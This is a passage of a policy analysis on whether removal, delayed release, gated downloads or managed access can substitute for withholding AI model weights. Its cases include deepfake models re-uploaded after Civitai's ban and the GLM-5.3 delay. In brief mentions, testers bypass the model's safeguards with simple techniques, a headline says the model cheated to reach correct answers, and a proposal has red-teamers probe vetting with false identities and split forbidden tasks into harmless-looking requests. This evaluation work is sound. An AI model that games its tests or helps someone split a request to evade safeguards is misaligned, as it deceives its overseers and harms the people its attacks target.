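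Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face. The reporter checked a list of the models Civitai had deleted, at least 50,000, against an index the archivists had built. The copies had bland names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them.

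### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the subject's explicit consent, but they didn't clearly forbid a model that only reproduces a face. The company did not reply to 404 Media. More than a week later the models were still up, and Transformer sent the company a list of addresses for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of the models but had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

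When Transformer checked again in 2026, some or all of those uploaders' files were gone, but most of their accounts remained and Hugging Face hosted many similar tools. The site therefore responded to complaints about particular files without stopping the supply of such tools.

That summer, Hugging Face also came under pressure over image-editing apps that run on its own machines. The non-profit AI Forensics prompted nine of the most popular apps to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a member asked what checks the company made before an app went public. Removal should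 work better against these apps than against model files, because visitors can use an app without receiving a copy of the model.

Nobody seems to have measured how much people used the banned Civitai models afterwards. The published counts show which files survived, but not how many people downloaded them or what they made with them.

### How much came back

About 10 per cent of the deleted models reappeared (5,000 of 50,000). Both counts are minimums, so the true share could be higher or lower. Using the Oxford study's count of 34,439 models instead of 50,000 would give 15 per cent, but that count dates from several months before the ban and excludes later uploads.

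The share of exposure restored through Hugging Face could differ from 10 per cent, because downloads were very uneven across models. The 100 most popular celebrity models, 0.3 per cent of the models, had 1.43 million downloads, or 9.6 per cent of the total. If the archivists saved popular models first, they restored much more than a tenth of the exposure.

Many of the models also depicted the same people. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 33,804 add-ons depicting real people on Civitai in January 2025 and could confidently identify 8,243 individuals among those depicted. Someone who wants to imitate a particular actress needs only one working model of her. If each of the 5,000 copies had depicted a different one of those individuals, 61 per cent of the individuals would still have had a model in circulation.

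However, a copy with a bland name is harder to find than a page with the actress's name on it, and some people will never hear of the index.

Suppose 1,000 people want such a model, and 300 of them already have it. Before the ban, all of the other 700 could have found one easily. Afterwards, copies exist for 60 per cent of the people they want to imitate, and half of those searching discover the index. The number who can still get a model is

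300 + (700 × 0.60 × 0.50) = 510

These numbers are invented, but they show how a site could permanently delete 90 per cent of the files yet reduce access by only 49 per cent. The result depends most on how many people already hold a copy and how many find the index, and nobody has measured either.

### When developers withdraw their own models

Developers have had even less success withdrawing whole base models. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the language model WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, saying it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights put copies back on Hugging Face almost at once. The team had released the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it had no obvious grounds for demanding their removal.

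Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024 without giving a public reason. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until somebody changed the address, but users soon posted a replacement. Hawkins and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face around the start of 2025, so people must have been downloading the copies in large numbers within months of the deletion.

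Neither case tests a determined attempt at removal. Microsoft and Runway took down their own pages, the licences allowed copying, and Hugging Face let the copies stay. Still, the WizardLM-2 case suggests that a developer who discovers a dangerous capability the day after release is probably too late to withdraw the model. The first people to download a popular model include some who enjoy archiving and modifying models, and any one of them can keep it available by reposting it.

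### Futile, or a useful obstacle?

Two studies of what happened later support the pessimistic reading. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed a 4chan forum where people request fake sexual images. Nearly all the explicit models shared there came through one archive site. Of the models on that site, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. The researchers conclude that hosting sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

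*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for image models that at least one major host's rules prohibit or restrict. Of 8,318 such models in an archive, 997 (12 per cent) were no longer on Civitai but were still accessible elsewhere. This share is lower than 63 per cent, probably because most of the sampled models produce general sexual content, much of which Civitai still allows.

Cui and colleagues counted models with working links, and Wang and colleagues started from an archive's contents. A model that vanished completely after its removal would appear in neither sample, so neither percentage is the share of removed models that came back.

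Removal may still discourage people who would use a model only if it were easy to find. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the makers of such images, at least for a time. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories and only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could close those accounts and block files with the same hashes. Re-uploaders can get past a hash check by altering a file slightly, but they have to do this for every file. Hugging Face had left prolific uploaders' accounts open, so the archive's survival is partly evidence of weak enforcement.

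However, the friction argument is weaker for this harm than it first appears. On the forum Cui and colleagues studied, most people who asked for images lacked the skill to make them and relied on a small group of regular producers, one of whom made 780 items in 41 days. A casual user who can't find a model can ask someone who has kept a copy. Removing models of celebrities also does little to protect users' classmates and colleagues. Of the images and videos, 55.8 per cent targeted non-celebrities, and newer tools need only one photograph of the victim.

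Removal therefore probably reduces casual use of the removed files, but the size of the reduction is unknown, and some casual users will get the same result another way. It offers far less protection than withholding against someone determined to find a dangerous model, because that person needs only one surviving copy.

### A before-and-after test

A proper test would compare downloads of removed models with those of similar models that stayed up. For the Civitai ban, the comparison group could have been add-ons for fictional characters, matched by upload date and earlier popularity. Researchers would need to count downloads on every major host, since downloads from the original page stop after removal. They could identify re-uploaded files by their hashes, even if the files had been renamed.

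Suppose the removed group had 10,000 downloads a week before the ban and 3,000 afterwards across all hosts, while the comparison group fell from 10,000 to 9,000. Without the ban, the first group would presumably also have fallen to 9,000. Removal therefore prevented 6,000 of the expected 9,000 weekly downloads, or 67 per cent. Over 26 weeks, that would be 156,000 downloads.

But people may rush to download models before a deadline. If the removed group had 20,000 more downloads than usual in the weeks before the ban, the net reduction is 136,000, or 58 per cent of the 234,000 expected downloads. This correction is too small if archivists made many of the extra downloads, because each archivist may supply thousands of other people.

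The count has to begin well before the announcement. Wang and colleagues found a burst of copying from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules and four weeks before it banned models of real people. A study that used early May as its baseline would have missed that burst.

Hugging Face would have to supply data from its own logs on which files people downloaded, because it publishes download counts only for whole repositories. Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the archive's repositories held more than 100 model files each.

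Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, so researchers should track what people make or ask for. Civitai once let users offer payment for content they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests posted up to January 2025 and identified 323 for imitations of real people. A similar count on sites that remained open would show whether demand moved there after the ban.

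Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, provide a good template for the analysis, although they studied forum posts rather than model files. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual videos, closed. They tracked weekly activity on three other sites and compared each deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of the same site's other sections that had matched the deepfake section's activity before the events.

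Activity rose on all three sites. One had 737 more deepfake posts a week than its synthetic control. Posts there had begun rising in March, before MrDeepfakes closed or Civitai introduced its ban, but the result held when the researchers moved the starting date back. MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 134 posts a week over its seven years, so users moving from there probably can't explain the whole increase. Better image tools may have contributed, and Civitai's ban fell in the same period.

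To judge whether chance could explain a result, the researchers repeated the calculation for each unaffected section as if it had been the affected one. On 4chan, the affected section changed the most of the ten sections, which would happen by chance one time in ten. A removal study using this method would need at least 19 comparison groups to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Random assignment would avoid most of these difficulties, but a site can't decently leave an abusive model online for an experiment. It could instead delete every such model at once and randomise how it handles re-uploads. For half of the deleted files, the site would automatically block re-uploads with the same hash. For the rest, it would wait for complaints, as Hugging Face seems to have mostly done. If the blocked files were as easy to find as the others six months later, hash checks would not be worth much.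 This trial would be cheap and would measure the part of removal that Hugging Face controls.

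## Testing staged and managed access

Removing a model does not stop anyone who already has the file from using it. Staged and managed access start earlier, while the developer still controls every copy, and they can protect about as well as withholding until that control ends.

| Arrangement | What the developer controls | When the control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before full release | Accounts, filters and logs on its hosted service | The day it publishes the weights |
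| Gated download | Who receives a copy, and on what contract terms | For each copy, largely on delivery; for everyone, when one recipient leaks it |
| Permanent hosted access for vetted users | Accounts, filters, logs and the model itself | When thieves take the weights; in effect, also when someone else publishes an equally capable model |

In the exposure formula, a delay shortens *t*, how long people can use the capability. A gated download lowers *p*, the chance that a given person gets a copy. Hosted access also lowers *p*, and good filters reduce how much capability a user can extract.

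A short delay does little by itself. In the worked example, publishing created 305.4 units of exposure over 12 months, and waiting 14 days would remove about 12 of them. The delay helps more if defenders use it to make repairs.

### GPT-2: nine months in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the largest one, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news and spam. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest on 5 November.

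During OpenAI's staged release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The second version scored 6.07, the third 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last step added much less than the one before, which made the largest version easier to release. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it could not see what people did with downloaded copies.

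By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 of computing time. OpenAI withheld its largest model for 264 days, but a substitute was available after 189, so withholding it for the last 75 days probably achieved little.

The case is a limited guide to newer models. Delaying a release helps most when defenders have something specific to repair, and a patch can't fix readers' susceptibility to fake news.

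### Gated downloads and the LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Within weeks hobbyists were running the models on laptops, and in July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

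A gate gets weaker as more people pass through it. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *q* of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If *q* is 0.1 per cent, an invented figure, the chance of a leak is 1 per cent for 10 recipients, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. In the worked example, a leak halfway through the year creates about 153 units of exposure. Giving the file to 10 recipients adds 1.5 expected units to the 0.6 that withholding leaves, while giving it to 1,000 adds 97. A gated download can come close to withholding if it is limited to a few laboratories, but probably not if it is open to the whole research community.

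Nobody knows the true value of *q*. A developer could lower it by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, so that leaks can be traced to the recipient. This would discourage researchers who fear for their careers from leaking the model, but it wouldn't stop someone from breaking into a researcher's server and stealing a copy.

### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, having made it by training GLM-5.2 further, on the same base. In its documentation, *GLM-5.3*, the company explains that it added exercises in finding software flaws and expected the model to improve at that. It did not expect the skill to grow so quickly, or the model to start planning complete multi-stage attacks.

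| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a flaw in a program | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Complete attack tasks, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Because of these skills, Z.AI said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, starting with a few launch partners. Z.AI also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate security testing (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026)). Ordinary customers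 could already use the model on Z.AI's service, with subscriptions from $18 a month (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI had worked with Z.AI on a risk framework, but nobody seems to have named an earlier case.

Z.AI presented the launch as a help to defenders. Since GLM-5.2 it had worked with Chinese security teams to search real software for flaws. After experts screened the results and removed duplicates, 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects remained, some in operating systems and browser engines. The oldest was about 40 years old. Z.AI's documentation rates 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian IT company noze, puts the same number in the critical and high classes,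 based on a reading of Z.AI's public register on 18 August. One security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56 per cent of the total. The count reflects months of work by earlier models and human experts, so it doesn't measure what GLM-5.3 contributed during the delay.

Sources disagree about when the weights appeared. The follow-up article from noze, *GLM-5.3*, and the hosting company Featherless' model page, *GLM 5.3* (2026), both give 25 August, three days before the deadline. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August. Z.AI may have created its page for the model on the 25th and opened it to the public on the 28th. The delay therefore lasted between 11 and 14 days.

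The GLM-5.3 licence adds one condition to the MIT licence. A company that sells access to models must pass a Z.AI security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.AI decides what the review covers. This gives it some influence over the largest cloud companies, but a smaller hosting company can offer the model without any review. The smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has a plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

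### What the delay changed

A delay gives outsiders a chance to test a model while the developer can still change its mind. For GLM-5.3, the main outside results came too late for that. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September (ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*), 34 days after the announcement and about three weeks after the weights appeared. Anthropic's results followed later that month. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports many benchmark scores but no findings from the safety evaluation, and doesn't explain what the company changed during the two-week delay.

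Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that testers can do useful work in such a short time. Moonshot launched K3 on its hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 attack-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

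Because of how K3 was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their tests. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish a full assessment of it. A developer that wants a full assessment before it publishes should therefore allow more than three weeks, or give the testers access before the announcement. It should also say in advance which result would make it postpone the release. If no result could change that decision, people would only learn from the test about a risk they already face.

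It is harder to tell how many flaws people fixed. On 18 August, Z.AI's register listed 53 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, meaning that the finders keep them secret while maintainers repair the software. Some embargoed flaws may already have had a fix, but 14 days is short for this work. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) describes large open-source projects that allow up to 90 days and whose processes are "bursting at the seams" with reports. In the same discussion, Dahlman (2026) notes that the list itself accepts embargoes of at most 14 days.

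Stronger models can add to the backlog. noze cites a CyberGym experiment in which AI agents caused 759 crashes in already patched software. Only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest versions, and human reviewers confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. If defenders spend a two-week head start sorting reports, they may complete few repairs.

The strengthened safeguards also had little visible effect. Irregular, an AI security company, tested the published version on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques bypassed the safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,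 researchers say*. Nobody outside Z.AI has published a comparison of the model before and after the safeguards were strengthened, so they may have improved in ways these tests missed.

Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged at the launch that it would lose control over how people modified and used the model once the weights were public. Its trusted access programme could therefore keep the sensitive functions from people outside the programme for two weeks at most.

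Nobody seems to have publicly linked a real attack to GLM-5.3. That is only slightly reassuring, because incident records rarely show which model an attacker used.

### How much a delay is worth

The benefit of a delay depends on how quickly people repair the systems that the model could attack. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are repaired every *h* days, the share still vulnerable after a delay of *D* days is

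(1/2)^(D / h)

With *h* at 30 days, a 14-day delay leaves 72 per cent of systems unrepaired on release day. If Z.AI published after 11 days, the figure is 78 per cent.

| Days to repair half of the remaining systems | Unrepaired after 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 14 | 50% | 23% | 1% |
| 30 | 72% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90 | 90% | 79% | 50% |
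| 180 | 95% | 89% | 71% |

An assessor can also calculate how much vulnerable time the delay removes. At a constant repair rate, the average system stays vulnerable for *h* / ln 2 days, which is 43 days when *h* is 30. Attackers who wait 14 days for the model lose about 12 of those 43 days. They lose nearly 8 of 10 days when *h* is 7, and 13 of 130 when *h* is 90. The delay cannot remove more days than its own length, so it does little against flaws that would stay open for months.

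Turning the formula round gives the delay needed to reach a chosen target:

D = h × log₂(1 / target share)

For the unrepaired share to fall to 10 per cent, a developer would have to wait 23 days if *h* is 7, 100 days if it is 30 and 299 days if it is 90. The developer of a leading closed model might manage 100 days, since open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, by AISI's figures. If a developer of open models waited that long, a rival would probably publish something similar first.

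Assuming a constant repair rate makes the delay look more effective than it is. Some owners never update. If they run 20 per cent of the systems, a 14-day delay leaves 78 per cent unrepaired instead of 72. Maintainers also need time to write a fix. If that takes 10 days, owners have only four days to install it, and 91 per cent of systems are still vulnerable when the delay ends. In the Heartbleed trial, repairs were quick at first but soon slowed. A developer should therefore use repair records for the kinds of systems its model threatens, and calculate the delay separately for browsers, which mostly update themselves, and for hospital equipment, which mostly doesn't.

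### Proposals for release in stages

Z.AI announced the length of its delay before it had finished testing. Thinking Machines, by contrast, proposed in July 2026 that a developer should widen access only when the evidence supports the next step. Each stage in its proposal has a purpose. The stages can end in publication, but a model may stay at an earlier stage if the evidence is bad. The last column of the table below suggests how an assessor could check whether a stage achieved its purpose.

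| Stage | Purpose | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the hosted model | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model | Flaws confirmed, fixed and installed |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it | Build tools that detect and block attacks | Tools in regular use, and what they catch |
| Vetted researchers examine the weights | Study how the model fails | Findings that changed the model or the release plan |
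| The public uses it under monitoring | Learn what people try to do with it | Share of planted harmful attempts that the provider notices |

Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to the private warning that security researchers give a software company before announcing a flaw. It admits that anyone given access to build defences could also misuse the model. Fine-tuning increases this danger, because a customer who retrains a hosted model can get more out of it than one who only asks it questions.

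The company published the weights of its own first model, Inkling, at launch and kept back only those of the smaller Inkling-Small until testing was complete, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Four outside organisations had tested Inkling, and the company had fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release would not add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The release fits the company's rule, but it means nobody has yet tried the full sequence on a model dangerous enough to need it.

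Thinking Machines leaves open how to measure whether society is ready for a release. The repair rate could be one measure of readiness for hacking. A developer might agree to publish when 90 per cent of a sample of exposed systems have the relevant fixes, and set a deadline for reviewing the decision if they don't. Readiness for a biological risk would need a different measure, such as whether companies that make DNA to order screen their customers.

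*Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes further by proposing stricter conditions for more capable models. Under this proposal, some weights might eventually be limited to verified users and approved purposes, which would be a permanent gated download.

China's approach is at an early stage. The tiers that Tse and colleagues recommend are voluntary, and Z.AI's two-week delay is the only known case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying the release of weights for safety. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The Straits Times, expects the leading Chinese laboratories to introduce corrective measures because the state governs them tightly. Delays would protect better if the government made them compulsory, because a careful developer would no longer have to fear a domestic rival publishing first.

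### Managed access to biological tools

Google DeepMind has offered several kinds of access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 without publishing the code. Scientists could use a website that limited daily predictions, barred commercial use and accepted only certain molecules. More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter of protest, partly because nobody could properly check the published results. In November DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use, and it now gives the weights to academics who apply.

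The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a model comparable to AlphaFold 3, in September 2024. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, under a licence that lets anyone use the weights for any purpose. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 therefore kept that kind of capability from the public for about four to six months.

This is imperfect evidence about safety controls. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but it also wanted to protect the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. The replications also don't show that anyone became more dangerous, because predicting a protein's structure is a long way from making a weapon. But they show how quickly academics and small companies can rebuild a biological model they want, often at much lower cost than a large language model.

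The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, has argued for managed access to biological tools, with stricter checks for the tools that could do more harm. A provider might ask for an institutional account and a stated purpose before it lets someone design viral proteins, while leaving low-risk tools open. But many of these tools come from university groups with nobody to process applications. A shared service could vet users for all these groups, so a researcher would have to apply only once.

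### Managed access to hacking models

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and unlike Z.AI's programme, these controls have no planned end (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

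The control over the model is permanent, but the capability soon became more widely available. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. People could download GLM-5.3 by the end of August, less than five months after Glasswing began. The two models may differ more on other tasks, though the US government put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American systems.

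Those months still had some value, because Glasswing's members could fix flaws that they would otherwise have fixed only after attackers had a similar tool. To judge how much, an assessor would need to know what share of the flaws the members fixed and how many users installed the fixes. Companies tend to announce the number of flaws found, which is a poor measure of that value.

### Borrowed evidence from genetic databases

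Custodians of genetic data have vetted users for much longer than AI companies. In 2007, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. A researcher states a purpose, their institution signs an agreement, and a committee checks that the purpose fits what the participants consented to.

NIH at first published summary statistics from these studies openly because it thought they could not identify anyone. In 2008 researchers showed how to work out from such statistics whether a particular person had taken part. NIH moved the files behind its access controls but could not recall the copies people already had. Developers of open weights face the same problem if someone discovers a dangerous use after release.

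Vetting has also failed with approved users. NIH concluded that a professor at Cleveland State University had broken the terms of his access in research on race and intelligence. It suspended his access, and the university dismissed him in 2022. He had passed the checks because his university post was genuine. He came to NIH's attention because he published his work, which someone who wanted to use a model for a cyberattack would not do.

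Several data custodians have since moved from downloads to hosted analysis. NIH's *All of Us* programme lets approved researchers analyse individual records on its own system without downloading them. UK Biobank used to send out copies of its data and now also relies on a hosted platform. This supports the view that a gated download is the weaker form of managed access, but it doesn't provide a leak rate for the AI model formula. Most applicants for genetic data are honest scientists, and a stolen health record is useless to most criminals, whereas a powerful hacking model would attract more determined applicants.

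### Testing the vetting

A vetting system can approve a misuser or turn away a legitimate user, and an assessor needs to know how often it makes each error. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them intend harm, and the system rejects 80 per cent of misusers and 5 per cent of everyone else. It admits two misusers and turns away about 500 legitimate applicants, or 62 for each misuser it stops. Because misusers are so rare, even a small rise in the share of legitimate applicants rejected excludes far more people than there are misusers to stop. That many wrongful rejections may be acceptable for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but probably not for one that writes better spam.

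The provider can measure wrongful rejections by having a second team review a random sample of refusals without seeing the first decision. It should report the results by country and type of institution, since independent researchers and people in poorer countries are the least likely to have the paperwork. It should also record how long decisions take, because a scientist who waits six months for access has in effect been refused for much of their project.

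Misusers are too rare to estimate the other error rate, the share of them who are approved, from real cases, so the provider has to create test cases. With the provider's agreement, testers could submit applications under invented identities, including some with a plausible but false research purpose, and count how many are approved. If none of 30 is approved, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 applications, again with none approved.

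Testers with approved accounts should then try to misuse the model in harmless ways, for example by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests. If vetting stops 80 per cent of misusers and monitoring catches half of the rest before they get useful help, 10 per cent succeed (0.20 × 0.50). But the same people may get past both measures, because an applicant skilled enough to fake a laboratory's records is probably also good at disguising their requests. The same testers should therefore try to get past both vetting and monitoring.

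A staged release would also allow a trial of the benefits. Z.AI offered to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model, and a developer with limited capacity could choose at random which volunteers to scan first. Half of the projects would get help at once and the others two weeks later. The researchers would need about 350 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 28 to 38 per cent in the share of flawed projects with a repair after 14 days. Z.AI's register covers only 269 projects, so several developers would have to pool their programmes. Serious flaws that are already known should be reported to the maintainers immediately, whichever group the project is in.

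### The people left out

Vetted access has drawbacks even when it works perfectly. During the delay, as noze points out, security teams could not run GLM-5.3 on private code inside their own networks. Researchers are also limited if they may only ask a model questions. Thinking Machines notes that direct study of open weights revealed how easily users can bypass or remove refusals. Some of the people who did this work had no close ties to a large laboratory and might not have passed its vetting.

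These costs lead to the objection that permanent managed access is the same as withholding. This is true of the weights, since the developer does not publish them, and withholding as defined at the start of the comparison already allows it to sell hosted access. A government that banned publication could not answer a developer's complaint about free expression by pointing out that the developer may still offer the model through a website.

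The arrangements can still differ greatly in what users may do. A service that lets approved researchers inspect the weights, fine-tune the model and publish critical results without needing permission preserves much more of the value of openness than a chat interface to the same model. An assessor should compare managed access with the form of withholding that would replace it. Vetted access is less restrictive than no access, but for most people it is more restrictive than a hosted service that anyone can join.

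A promise to publish later also matters only if somebody can hold the developer to it. A release date, or a published condition such as a repair rate, would let outsiders see whether a delay was still temporary. Without either, the developer can keep extending the review, and an excluded researcher cannot tell staged release from withholding.

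## Running the comparison with withholding

To decide whether a milder measure can replace withholding, a developer needs to know how much extra exposure the measure would probably allow, and how much it might allow if that estimate is wrong. Medical researchers face a similar question when they ask whether a gentler drug can replace one that already works. Their method, the non-inferiority test, is the best template available. But it is harder to apply to open-weight models, because medical trials can include thousands of patients and doctors can stop a treatment.

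### Why "no significant difference" proves nothing

Finding no significant difference in exposure between withholding and an alternative doesn't show that the two protect equally well. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the two options were identical, and data from a small study are rarely surprising. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that such a test can provide evidence against "no effect" but never for it.

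Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise projects that counted a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat found no statistically significant effect. Researchers can almost always get that outcome by using small enough samples. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could get a non-significant result the same way, by testing ten people instead of a thousand.

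Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared two rules a company could follow when updating an AI model: release the update unless the data show significant harm, or release it only if the data rule out harm beyond a set tolerance. They calculated an example in which the update lowered a score by 0.20, the tolerance was 0.05, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) was 0.10. Under the first rule, the company would release the harmful update 56 per cent of the time, and under the second, 0.08 per cent.

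They also simulated updates that had to be acceptable in all 32 areas but were slightly too harmful in one. The "no detected harm" rule released 99.7 per cent of these, compared with 2.6 per cent for the stricter rule. Checking more areas made the "no detected harm" rule worse, because it required stronger evidence of harm in each area to avoid false alarms.

The remedy is to test whether any difference is too small to matter, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends. This requires first deciding how large a difference would matter.

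### How drug regulators do it

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the method. Researchers start with earlier trials that compared the established drug with a placebo, and take a cautious estimate of its effect, usually the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. They then set the margin, which is how much of that effect a new drug may lose. Finally, they compare the two drugs directly and calculate a confidence interval for how much less effective the new drug is. The new drug passes if the upper end of that interval is below the margin.

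The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The agency wanted reteplase to keep at least half of the 2.1 points, so the margin was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in deaths larger than this margin, and the FDA approved reteplase.

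CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, has an extension for non-inferiority trials. Researchers using it should state and justify the margin, explain whether their trial resembles those that showed the older treatment worked, and report the confidence interval against the margin. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* keeps the extension in use until an updated version appears. An AI developer could follow the same reporting rules with almost no extra work.

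### A worked comparison

These numbers are invented, and they are separate from the earlier exposure example. Suppose exposure would be 100 if a developer published a model with no protective measure, and 20 if it withheld the weights. Withholding then prevents 80 units. The 95 per cent interval for that effect runs from 70 to 90, so the cautious estimate is 70. The assessor decides that an alternative must keep 80 per cent of it, which means it may lose 20 per cent:

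margin = 0.20 × 70 = 14

The alternative scores 30, so it allows 10 units more than withholding. If the standard errors are 3 for the alternative and 2 for withholding, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(3² + 2²) = 3.61

and the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is

10 + 1.96 × 3.61 = 17.1

That is above 14, so the alternative fails. The loss might be too large, but the study hasn't shown that it is. If both standard errors were half as large, which would take about four times as much data, the upper end would be 10 + 1.96 × 1.80 = 13.5, and the alternative would pass.

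The alternative is worse than withholding in both versions, since neither full confidence interval (2.9 to 17.1 and 6.5 to 13.5) includes zero. It passes the non-inferiority test in the larger study because the upper limit of 13.5 is below 14, the largest loss the assessor agreed in advance to accept. The term "non-inferior" is therefore misleading, and the FDA warns that a pass rarely justifies calling two drugs equivalent.

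A much less precise study would have made the alternative look better. If the original standard errors had been twice as large, the interval would have run from −4.1 to 24.1. An ordinary test would then have found no significant difference, even though the alternative might have allowed more than twice as much exposure as withholding.

If the true difference is 10, the larger study still has only about a 60 per cent chance of passing. Raising that to 80 per cent would take more than six times as much data as the first study. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real models that recognise digits, it kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to certify a new one. Under this test, an underfunded study will nearly always result in a finding for withholding, so an assessor should check before starting whether a good alternative would have a fair chance of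 passing.

### Choosing the margin

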